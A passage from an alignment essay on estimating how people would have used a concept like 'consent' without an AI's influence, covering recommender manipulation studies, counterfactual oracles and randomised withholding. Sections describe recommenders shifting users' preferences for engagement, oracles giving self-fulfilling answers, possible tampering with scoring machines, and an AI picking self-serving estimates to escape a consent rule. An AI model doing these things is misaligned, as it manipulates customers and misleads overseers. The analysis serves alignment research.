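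*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), a study from inside Netflix, gives the most convincing separation of taste from recommendation so far. It models the choices of two million Netflix users in the United States. In the model, a title's appeal to a user is the user's taste for it plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. Netflix adds some random variation to its recommendations in order to learn, which lets the researchers estimate the bonus separately. They checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which they showed some categories of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with how they did switch.

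They found that replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would cut viewing by 16%, and that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance of that user watching it. The 2017 paper used star ratings rather than viewing, but the result still makes it risky to assume that a recommender has little influence. Researchers without such experiments are cautious about recommender logs. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses them only as a secondary check, because a model trained on them may learn what the recommender showed.

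Even the Netflix study does not recover what people would have liked without Netflix. The model infers a user's taste from what they have watched, and earlier recommendations shaped that history. With the bonus removed, the model therefore predicts what people with their present tastes would choose on a day without recommendations. The equivalent for "consent" would be to ask people about one-tap agreements on a day when the AI is silent, after five years in which it had talked to them mostly about such agreements.

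## Simulated users who meet a random recommender

To estimate the tastes people would have developed without years of recommendations, researchers need a model of how tastes change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built one using only the kind of data a recommender collects while running. They trained a neural network on users' histories to learn how preferences respond to what a recommender shows, whereas Sinha and colleagues had assumed an equation for the recommender's influence and inverted it.

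### Learning how preferences change

At each step, the recommender shows the user a selection of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The records contain the slates and the picks but not the preferences behind them, so the researchers assume a rule that links the two:

P(x | s, u) ∝ s(x) · exp(β · u·x)

The left side is the probability that a user with preferences u picks item x from slate s, and ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, s(x) is x's share of the slate, u·x measures how well the item matches the user's preferences, and β sets how consistently the user picks good matches. If β is 0, the user picks at random from the slate.

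The network takes a user's past slates and picks and gives a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule turns this into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users actually picked. The training data never includes the preferences themselves. Earlier simulation studies specified by hand how preferences change, but this one assumes only the choice rule.

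To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researchers use the network to simulate users. At each step, the new recommender offers a slate, the network predicts the user's pick, and both go into the user's history. The researchers average many of these runs to see where users' preferences would end up.

This forecasts the future of people whom the old recommender has already influenced. Counterfactual usage corresponds instead to how their preferences would have developed if the new recommender had been there from the start. To estimate that, a second network infers users' starting preferences from their later picks, and a third simulates forward from those preferences. The data never show how preferences would have developed under the new recommender, so the third network learns by reconstructing what users did under the old one. Applying it to another recommender relies on the stable-mechanism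 condition of Everitt and colleagues.

### Scoring a recommender by natural preferences

Carroll and colleagues use "natural preference shifts" to mean the changes in preferences that would occur under a random recommender, which fills its slates at random from the available content. They treat this as an approximation to having no recommender. They trust these shifts only not to be especially harmful, without claiming that natural preferences are the right ones, so a recommender that shifts preferences differently deserves a closer look.

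Each recommender gets three scores, each the sum of u·x over the items users picked. The engagement score uses the preferences users had when they made each pick. The other two use their initial preferences and their natural preferences.

In the experiment, preferences and items are points on a circle, and u·x is the cosine of the angle between them. If a recommender has moved a user to 270° and the user picks an item at 270°, the engagement score is 1, the maximum. If the user would have been at 80° under the random recommender, the same pick scores cos(190°), or −0.98, by natural preferences.

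### The experiment

The simulated users start with preferences near 130° and, following a model from economics, drift towards preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy easily. The researchers made users more consistent in their picks around 80° and much more consistent around 270°. Consistent users yield more engagement, so a recommender that plans ahead can increase it by moving users to 270°. Under the random recommender, users drift towards 80°.

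The data were 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, with 7,500 used for training and the rest for checking. One recommender produced half of the histories. It showed the full range of content 80% of the time and otherwise showed a slate of mostly one type, chosen at random. A second recommender produced the other half and always showed a slate of mostly one type, also chosen at random.

The researchers then trained two recommenders by reinforcement learning. The short-sighted one maximises engagement from the next pick, and the long-horizon one maximises total engagement. They also trained a penalised version of each, which maximises the sum of the three scores. For the first comparison, they used the true simulated users instead of the network.

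| Recommender | Engagement | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender earns the most engagement by shifting users' preferences towards those that are easiest to satisfy. By their natural preferences, the same users would on balance have disliked what they picked. Penalised training reduces the recommender's engagement by about 30% and raises the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. Some of that rise is by construction, because the penalised recommender was trained on the same sum that the table reports. The result shows that a recommender can avoid the shift and keep most of its engagement, but it doesn't show that the sum measures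 what is good for people. Carroll and colleagues also designed the users so that manipulation would increase engagement, and they note that this need not hold in every real setting.

### An estimate that favours the worst recommender

A company cannot look up its users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the exercise with the network, using it to score the long-horizon recommenders and to train new ones.

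| Long-horizon recommender | By natural preferences: true | Estimated | Sum: true | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on true users | −1.09 | 2.05 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on true users | 4.57 | 3.88 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained on the network | −1.83 | 1.48 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on the network | 4.43 | 4.41 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The network correctly ranks each penalised recommender above its unpenalised counterpart. But when scoring by natural preferences, it puts both unpenalised recommenders more than 3 points too high and the penalised ones about right or slightly too low. The largest overestimates are therefore for the recommenders that manipulate users most.

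A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two recommenders, but not for applying a threshold like the one in the consent example. If a regulator allowed any recommender that scored above zero by natural preferences, the estimates would lead it to allow both manipulative recommenders, although their true scores are negative.

The network can predict people's actual preferences accurately and still be wrong about the preferences they would have had. For the unpenalised recommender trained on the network, the estimated engagement was 6.49, close to the true figure of 6.40. The error appeared when the network had to predict preferences that the users never developed.

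Carroll and colleagues mention the optimism only in passing. One likely cause is the training data. Both recommenders that generated it chose their slates at random, so it contains few if any users whom a recommender had pushed steadily in one direction. The optimism may also arise because the network infers starting preferences from picks the recommender has already influenced. If it counts some of the acquired taste as original, it underestimates the manipulation. For the user whom a recommender moved from 80° to 270°, if the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to the user ending up at 270° anyway, the estimated score per pick is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.98), or 0.01, when the true score is −0.98.

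A separate test fits this second explanation. The researchers used the second and third networks to estimate what individual users' preferences would have been under the random recommender. These estimates were somewhat worse than the forecasts, which the researchers attribute partly to imprecise estimates of starting preferences and partly to the change of recommender.

The two penalised recommenders show a smaller problem. The one trained on the network scores higher by the network's estimate, but the other is actually better. The difference is slight, but *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) describes the general risk that systems trained on simulated users can exploit quirks of the simulation and look better than they are, and that small errors in the simulated responses can build up over many steps.

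### What observed choices can confirm

The researchers could detect these errors only because they had programmed the simulated users and knew their preferences. With real people, they could check only whether the network predicts what users pick next. That check can still expose a wrong choice rule. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network one, its predictions of picks got worse.

Good predictions can't confirm the rule, though, because different preferences can lead to the same choices. Suppose the purchasing AI estimates how many customers regard a tap as consent from how many dispute their one-tap charges, and 20% do. If everyone who feels they never consented disputes the charge, 80% regard a tap as consent. If only one in three of them disputes it, 60% feel they never consented and just 40% regard a tap as consent. Both rules predict the observed 20%, but the 50% threshold lies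 between their answers. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method may therefore fail to identify the correct preferences. This problem did not cause trouble in their simulation, where they restricted the network's output to a few bell-shaped curves around the circle.

A simulator can also predict users accurately under the old recommender and still be wrong under a new one. A live experiment can test this. *UserArena* (2026) repeated a real trial of two ways of ranking products with 10,000 simulated shoppers. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real difference in click-through rate. Five others reproduced 30% or less, and two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, overstated the difference. This is only one trial, but it suggests that simulated users often react too weakly to a change in what they see. A simulator with that fault would also understate how much a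 manipulative recommender influences people.

Developers already train recommenders on simulated reactions. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) does so with a small language model, and reports a correlation of 0.70 between the simulated rewards and users' ratings. This is good evidence about the ratings people gave with the histories they had, but much weaker evidence about the ratings they would have given after a different history.

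### Does a random recommender stand for no recommender?

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the preferences of someone who could look through all the content and choose freely. Nobody can do that, so they settle for random slates, which at least remove the recommender's own choices. But a random feed also affects the simulated users, who drift from 130° towards 80° because a random feed suits them better there. Real people without a recommender would instead search, ask friends or leave the site. A random feed also draws on existing content, much of which creators may have made to suit the old recommender.

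The random recommender has a practical advantage, because half of the training data came from one much like it. With the recommender off, there would have been no slates or picks for the network to learn from. In the consent example, the equivalent would be an AI that makes random remarks about one-tap agreements for five years. The rule requires the share of speakers who would call a tap consent after five years in which the AI said nothing about such agreements, and that share may differ from the share after five years of random remarks.

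Researchers who study social media disagree about the right baseline. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, most use a feed in reverse chronological order, while others use a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models both a random and a chronological feed. Its data do not include whom a user follows, so it counts a user as following any account they engaged with in the previous period. If a recommender influenced that engagement, some of that influence remains in the baseline.

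Taking people off a platform gives a more direct comparison. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election. They consumed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. But the participants had used Facebook before the study and their friends presumably stayed on it, so the study doesn't show what they would have been like if Facebook had never existed.

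### If the preferences were known

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by some of the same researchers as the 2022 study, sets the estimation problem aside. It assumes that the designer knows every reward function a person could come to have and how the AI's actions change which one they have. Its question is which of these functions the AI should serve.

In the study's main example, an AI can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates each exposure −100 and inaction 10. Once exposed, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure 100 and inaction −100, and he returns to his old view if the AI stops. Over three steps, constant exposure earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by the ratings Bob gives at the time, and inaction earns 30. An AI that maximises those ratings therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although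 he objects at the start. The study compares this objective with seven others, using Bob and a few similar examples.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Pays for converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Pays for converting Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, keeps him one |
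| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been under inaction | Leaves Bob alone, but serves clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if preferences develop as they would under inaction | In most examples, allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer selects | The designer must know which version is right |
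| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

The natural shifts objective is the closest to a rule based on counterfactual usage, and it is the one that pushes Parfit's would-be poet into poetry. It also fails in the clickbait example, because people who have never been served clickbait enjoy it, and the objective keeps using their ratings after the real user has become disillusioned. Both failures would occur even if natural preferences were estimated perfectly.

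ParetoUD takes the most cautious approach. It permits a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. From the permitted policies, it picks one that no other improves on for all versions. Bob's original self rates any exposure below inaction, so the AI must do nothing. The study concludes that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Its tiny examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The study also acknowledges that readers may disagree about which influence is bad.

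A variation on Bob's case shows why a better formula may not help. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudge beforehand but is glad of it once she has energy. The ratings and the effects of each action are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only this information can treat them differently.

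Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and they argue that AI systems cannot avoid influencing preferences. They would let an AI improve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit caps the conflict the AI may create between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, and another caps how much the person may regret the outcome at the end. The regret limit is weak on its own because an AI that changes someone's preferences also changes what they will regret, so the proposal includes protection against manipulation. All of these limits apply to preferences the AI must infer from its own interactions with the person.

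## Questions whose answers are withheld at random

The network that Carroll and colleagues trained had to predict preferences that no user had ever developed. A designer can avoid part of that difficulty by having the AI stay silent in a few randomly chosen cases and observing what happens without its contribution. The first proposals of this kind were for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions.

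### Scoring the answers nobody reads

An oracle can affect the world through its answers. If a trusted oracle predicts that a company will do well, investors may buy its shares, and the company may then do well because of the prediction. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed the counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive.

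The oracle writes an answer o to a question about some future quantity F, such as a company's profit. With a small probability, the system then hides the answer from everyone, which is called an erasure event, E. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer against it. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. The reward is therefore

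R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of F. One example is the squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)², which gives

average reward = −P(E) · [(m − o)² + v]

Here m is the average value of F after an erasure and v is its variance. Nobody reads an erased answer, so o cannot change m or v, and the oracle does best by answering m, the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because its reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as a twin network, like the one Everitt and colleagues used, in which the actual world has no effect on the reward.

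Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people saw it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on public predictions did not fall to zero, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if nobody saw the prediction. An oracle scored on its public predictions could have answered 10.5, which would have come true because people saw it (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

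Armstrong later showed that the design works without a reward. A predictor reads a sequence of past observations and forecasts the next one, and the system adds a special marker to the sequence after each erasure. The predictor always forecasts as if the marker had just appeared. The difference between this forecast and its forecast without the marker measures how much the published answer could influence events. For the company in the example, the forecasts would be 6 and 10.5.

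*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the oracle's planning model, so people can read every real answer. But then there is no real data on what happens after an erasure, so the forecast depends on the model being accurate, just as the gridworld agents depended on their priors.

Real erasures provide that evidence, but only for questions whose answers someone later observes. If we ask whether a medical treatment will work and the system erases the answer, doctors still have to try the treatment before we can check the prediction. Erasing an answer also removes only that answer's effect. Suppose we ask an oracle what share of speakers will call a one-tap agreement consent next year. If the answer is erased, nobody sees it, but the speakers have still spent five years talking to the purchasing AI. The oracle would correctly answer about 70%, which is not the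 share who would have called it consent without the AI.

### Asking a person once in 100,000 times

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar scheme, counterfactual oversight, for decisions that need human judgement. *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the former website Arbital, describes an AI that flips a heavily biased coin before acting. With a probability of, say, 0.001%, it consults a person. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have told it and acts on the prediction. Since the AI can't foresee the coin flip, it is predicting the result of a consultation that might really happen.

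The purchasing AI could use this scheme to decide whether a tap counts as consent. A reviewer could spend an hour on one purchase in 100,000, while the AI handled the rest in seconds. Collecting 10,000 judgements at that rate would take a billion purchases. Christiano expects a capable AI to need few direct observations, because it can learn about people's judgements in other ways, but a weak one may have to consult people often.

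Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends choosing cases at random for human labelling only after the AI has made its decision. If the AI can't predict which cases will be checked, it can't behave well only on those, so its record on them is a fair sample of its record overall.

Wei Dai's forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) points out that Armstrong's erasures amount to selecting training cases at random, since an erasure just means that the system has picked that case for training. The post also lists problems that random selection leaves open, such as the possibility that training produces a system that scores well but pursues a different goal. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine does the scoring, so a capable system might tamper with it. Dai replied that the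 risk seems much smaller when the score is a simple distance between a stored answer and a label that the oracle had no part in producing.

Even if training goes as intended, counterfactual oversight estimates what a reviewer would say today, after five years of the AI's influence, which is a different question from the one in the consent rule.

### Oracles that are not silent together

Erasing one oracle's answer doesn't stop people from reading the answers of others. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against responding to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle might predict this and would then forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe a case where nobody does this, but OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle that forecasts semiconductor prices.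 Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer, but still accounts for people reading the other's.

Suppose two oracles, A and B, predict the profit of the fictional company that would earn 6 unaided, and their erasures are rare and independent. When A's answer is erased, people still read B's. If B's answer is 6, the profit will then be 7.8, so A's best answer is 7.8. B's best answer is then 8.88, A's is 9.53, and so on up to 10.5, the self-fulfilling figure that the erasures were meant to rule out. If a single random draw erased both answers, both oracles would predict 6.

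A commenter on Dai's post raises the same objection and says the missing coordination is a shared draw. When Dai asked for a concrete example, the commenter suggested several groups that each build an oracle for the stock market. Competing firms would have to agree on one random number generator and on when to use it.

A comment on the post *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* proposed a different fix, in which each oracle supposes that its own algorithm outputs nothing, and therefore that every other system running the same computation outputs nothing too. Another commenter doubted that this would work unless whoever asks the question already has the other oracle in mind. The reply was that the oracle could search its simulation of the world for any process with the same logical structure as itself and delete that process's output, though the commenter admitted that it might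 be hard to define formally what counts as a computation. The fix also seems to do little about an oracle with a different design.

Rubi and Johannes conclude that the safe counterfactual is a world where oracles cannot exist, and that nobody knows how to train for it, because no training case can come from such a world. They suggest a fallback in which a simple oracle with fixed answers replaces the real one, so the real oracle predicts what would happen if people read the fixed answers. They also note that an erased answer leaks when people ask the question again in other words, which they probably will if they want the answer.

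### Withholding the AI from people

The firm behind the purchasing AI could also use randomisation to measure usage directly. It could withhold the AI from some people at random and later ask them whether a tap is consent. This design randomises whether people have the AI at all, whereas Yakura and colleagues randomised which word a chatbot used. Wary people are equally likely to end up in either group, so wariness no longer confounds the comparison.

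The result can be very precise. If p is the share of people in the withheld group who call a tap consent and n is the number of people asked, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With a share of 50% and 10,000 people, the standard error is √(0.25 / 10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point, so the estimate would usually fall within one point of the true share for the withheld group.

But the people whose answers are withheld still live among speakers the AI has influenced, so interference remains. In this version of the invented example, the AI's direct effect on its users is 5 points, and its effect through other people reaches everyone.

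| Percentage points | Drift model | Persuasion model |
|---|---|---|
| Share before deployment | 40 | 40 |
| Rise without the AI | 15 | 5 |
| AI's influence through other people | 10 | 20 |
| Share in the withheld group | 65 | 65 |
| AI's direct influence | 5 | 5 |
| Share among users | 70 | 70 |
| Counterfactual usage | 55 | 45 |

The experiment measures an effect of 5 points under both models. Under the persuasion model, it misses the 20 points that come through other people, however large the sample. The withheld group's 65% would then allow the AI to rely on taps, although the true figure is 45%.

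Studies of writing have the same gap. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looks for traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts. When a language model rewrote the abstracts, these traces weakened by more than the difference between papers from before and after such models spread. The paper notes that familiarity with AI text may also be changing how people write unaided, but it does not measure this.

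How long a firm withholds the AI from a customer also matters. If it does so for one purchase rather than five years, the experiment measures only what the latest conversation would have added, much as the Netflix model covers only a day without recommendations.

### Eight musical worlds

The MusicLab experiment, which Sinha and colleagues used to test their method, did observe uninfluenced choices. Salganik and colleagues recruited 14,341 people, most of them through a website for teenagers, and showed them 48 songs that they could play, rate and download. Some participants saw only the song and band names, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

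The researchers ran the experiment twice. They strengthened the signal the second time by sorting the songs by downloads for the influenced participants. Each time, they randomly assigned 20% of participants (about 1,400 people) to the independent group and 10% (about 700) to each of eight influenced "worlds". Every world began with zero downloads and counted only its own, so the experiment produced eight separate histories of the same market.

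A song's share of all downloads differed more between two influenced worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, and the gap was wider in the second experiment. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, which came first in one world and 40th in another. Songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly elsewhere, and those that did worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Downloads were also more concentrated on a few hits in every influenced world than among independent listeners. People downloaded about as many songs whether or not they saw the download counts (1.2 each with the counts and 1.1 without in the first experiment), so the counts mainly changed which songs they chose.

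Several features of the experiment made this possible. Salganik and colleagues had built the whole market, so they controlled what each person saw. They chose obscure bands, excluding any that had played in more than ten states or more than 15 concerts in the past 30 days. Neither a college radio DJ nor a music editor recognised any of the bands or songs. To limit influence between groups, the researchers excluded data from people who had heard about a particular song from a friend, and anything a participant did more than two hours after registering. They could not rule out all contact between groups, but contact would have made the groups more alike, so the measured differences are if anything too small.

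A word like "consent" offers none of these advantages, since people have used it all their lives and talk to one another for years. Even the independent group is the wrong model for counterfactual usage, because speakers would still have influenced each other without the AI. The right comparison would be a set of worlds where people talk freely and the AI is absent. MusicLab suggests that usage might differ between such worlds, perhaps reaching 45% in one and 55% in another because of who happened to say what early on. Counterfactual usage would then be a distribution of outcomes, and the rule would have to specify whether to use the average, the most likely value or something more cautious. Word usage probably varies less than the popularity of pop songs, because people need to understand each other, but nobody has run the experiment for words.

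*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' download counts so that less popular songs appeared more popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Similarly, an AI that told people "most customers regard a tap as consent" might make that become true.

### Withholding the AI from whole communities

The firm can withhold the AI from whole towns instead of individuals to capture influence that passes between people. Under the persuasion model, the share in a withheld town would be 45% if no influence reached it from outside.

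Withholding the AI from whole towns makes the estimate less precise. Suppose towns differ from one another by a standard deviation of 8 points for reasons unrelated to the AI, and the firm withholds the AI from ten of them. The standard error of their average is then at least 8 / √10, or 2.5 points, however many residents the firm surveys. If the ten towns average 45%, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 51%, which includes the threshold. The firm would need 256 towns to get back to a standard error of half a point. The AI's influence also crosses town borders through television, work and relatives. If half of the 20 points reached the towns without the AI, they would average 55% and the AI would get its permission.

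A firm that can't leave any town without the AI could vary the share of residents who have it from town to town. Suppose influence through other people grows in proportion to the share of people using the AI. Where everyone else uses it, residents without it are at 65% under both models. Where half the town uses it, they would be at 55% under the persuasion model and 60% under the drift model. Extending a straight line through these points to a town with no users gives 45% and 55%, the correct answers. This design can therefore distinguish the two models, which the simpler experiment could not.

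This estimate assumes that influence rises in a straight line with the share of a town covered. Habits of speech may spread more like an infection, with half a town passing on nearly as much influence as a whole one. If the withheld residents of half-covered towns were at 63% on the persuasion model, the line would give 61% when the true figure is 45%.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses the ban to measure how ChatGPT affected software developers. It compares the change in Italy with the change in other countries and finds that developers' output fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban.

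That figure is probably too small, because the study counts some Italians who got round the ban as people who lost access. If a third of users had kept their access, a true fall of 12% would have shown up as 8%. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) examined the use of Tor, software that can get past such blocks, and compared Italy with a synthetic control. It concludes that the drop in output was short-lived because people found ways to reach ChatGPT.

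The ban also covered only one product. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available. People would have many more substitutes under a similar ban today, so it would measure the effect of losing one chatbot rather than that of AI.

These studies measured output, which can fall within a day of losing a tool. How people use a concept would be harder to study this way. Italians had already had access to ChatGPT for four months, and people who have learned to call a tap on a screen "consent" won't unlearn it because they lose access.

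The release of an AI avoids this problem if it reaches some places later than others. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that variation in the complexity of people's writing on online platforms dropped sharply around the launch of ChatGPT. But it compares writing before and after the launch, with no region that got ChatGPT later, so anything else that changed in late 2022 could have contributed to the drop.

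China, Russia and North Korea banned ChatGPT before Italy did. They differ from Italy in so many other ways that a comparison would be hard to interpret, and Chinese companies now supply their own chatbots.

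## An AI that estimates for itself what people would have meant

Withholding an AI at random, or studying places that banned it, can narrow the range of possible answers, but neither is likely to settle how people would have used "consent" without it. Someone then has to choose a figure from the remaining range. In the consent example, any figure from 40% to 60% fits the data, and the AI may treat a tap as consent only if the figure is at least 50%. If the AI makes the estimate, its choice of figure determines whether it may treat a tap as consent.

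### Weighing the range or picking from it

One kind of estimator averages the models' estimates, weighted by how probable each model is. It might give 60% probability to the persuasion model, under which counterfactual usage is 45%, and 40% to the drift model, under which it is 55%. Its estimate is then 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 55 = 49%, and the AI may not rely on taps. Another kind looks for the most useful figure the data allow. It reports 55%, or 60% if nobody objects, and the AI relies on taps.

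Both answers fit the surveys, so checking the fit can't tell the two estimators apart. The weighing estimator would change its answer given new evidence about drift, but not because the AI's interests changed. The picking estimator would report 40% if it worked for customers who were disputing their one-tap charges. Its estimates are self-serving, meaning they err toward whatever makes the AI's goal easier to reach.

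The errors add up over many words. Suppose the AI faces 100 words in the same position as "consent", and the odds of 60 to 40 are right. Picking the useful figure gives it permission every time, wrongly in about 60 cases. Weighing never gives it permission, which is wrong in about 40 cases, but in those cases the AI misses some purchases and doesn't charge anyone without consent.

### Three routes to a convenient figure

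An AI can reach a self-serving estimate on purpose, through training that rewards results, or through selection among honest estimates.

An AI would deliberately bias its estimate only if it had a goal other than following the rule. If it cared only about the rule, it would gain nothing by fooling itself, because believing that usage would have been 55% does not make it so. But an AI trained mainly to complete purchases might treat the rule as an obstacle, and it would then have a reason to report 55% even if it thought 45% more likely. It could do this without falsifying any data, by assuming that usage was drifting by 3 points a year instead of 1. Uninfluenceable learning removes the motive to change what people mean, but it still relies on the AI to be honest about the evidence.

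Training can produce the same bias in an AI that has no such plan. Suppose the AI sometimes assumes 3 points of drift a year and completes the purchase, and sometimes assumes 1 point and asks the customer first. A completed purchase earns 1 point of reward. Asking earns 0.5 on average, because half the customers then drop out. If a reviewer judges that the AI broke the rule, it loses 5 points of reward. Both assumptions fall within the range the data allow, so reviewers can rarely show that either is wrong. If they object to one completed purchase in 20, completing without asking earns an average of 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.75, and training strengthens the habit of assuming fast drift. Training would favor asking only if reviewers objected to more than one completed purchase in ten. The trained AI might sincerely believe that drift was fast.

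Selection can bias an estimate even without a motive or a reward. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. This is because the chosen option tends to be one whose value was overestimated.

The AI can defensibly estimate counterfactual usage in many ways, by varying the years it projects from, the words it uses for comparison or the phrasing of the survey question. Lee's single-word figure for 2026, for example, changed by a few points with the projection rule. Suppose the AI has ten estimates that are each right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean,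 so the highest estimate, which suits the AI best, overstates the truth by an average of 1.54 × 5, or about 7.7 points. If the truth is 45%, that estimate averages 52.7%, which would be enough for the AI to get permission.

| Readings to choose from | Average overstatement of the highest | Chance that at least one reaches 50% if the truth is 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 16% |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 40% |
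| 10 | 7.7 points | 82% |
| 100 | 12.5 points | over 99% |

The average of the ten readings would have been a good estimate, with a standard error of only 1.6 points. Real readings would share some errors because they draw on the same surveys. If half the variance is common to all ten, the overstatement falls to about 5.4 points, still enough to pass the threshold.

*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the original paper's simulated figures but kept its finding that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. The ten readings all estimate the same number, so there are no differences in true value to offset the errors.

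Even when the AI doesn't choose the estimator, selection by companies or customers can bias it. A company might test ten versions and keep the one that gives the best sales, or ten companies might compete until customers settle on the assistant that interrupts them least. The estimator in use would then be biased even if every candidate were an honest attempt to estimate what people would have meant.

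### Why later evidence need not expose the error

A firm that picks the most promising of ten projects tends to overestimate what that project will earn, an error known as the optimiser's curse, but it can correct the estimate once it sees the actual earnings. An AI that overestimates counterfactual usage can't discover its error this way, because no one can observe the world without the AI.

New surveys of actual usage do not help much. If 76% of speakers call a tap consent a year later, the survey still does not show how much of the rise would have happened without the AI. The range of possible counterfactual usage also widens over time. The original range allowed for up to 20 points of drift in five years, or 4 points a year. If that yearly limit holds for ten years, the range runs from 40% to 80%, so an AI that reported 55% in the fifth year looks even safer in the tenth.

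When the AI acts on its estimate, it also changes the record. Once it relies on taps, they become common and people get used to them, so usage may rise well above 50%, which makes the old estimate look cautious. If customers complain instead, the complaints don't count under the counterfactual rule.

Evidence can still rule out particular models, but an AI that picks its readings can replace a refuted one with the next most convenient. It will have a convenient reading available until the evidence puts the whole range below 50%.

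### Judging a tap by the usage of another world

So far the unknown figure has been a share of all speakers, which an experiment on whole societies could in principle reveal, as MusicLab did for songs. A stricter rule would let the AI charge a customer only if, without the AI, that same customer would have called the tap consent. This rule combines a tap made in a world with the AI and a judgement the customer would have made in a world without it.

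Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call a quantity cross-world if it gives one variable two different values at once. T(1) is whether a customer taps when the AI is present, and C(0) is whether that customer would call a tap consent when the AI is absent. The stricter rule depends on how T(1) and C(0) are related within the same person, but each person either has the AI or doesn't, so we can't observe both.

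Trust is an example of why this matters. In the invented figures below, half of all people are trusting by temperament, and nobody has measured which people these are.

| Group | Share of people | Tap when the AI is present | Would call a tap consent without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| Wary | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 45% |

A perfect experiment would assign people at random to a society with the AI or one without it, and it would reveal only the bottom row. Estimating how many of the people who tap would have called it consent without the AI requires an assumption. The simplest is cross-world independence, under which whether a person taps in one world is unrelated to their judgement in the other. This gives 45%. But 80% of the people who tap are trusting, so the true share is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 15% = 63%.

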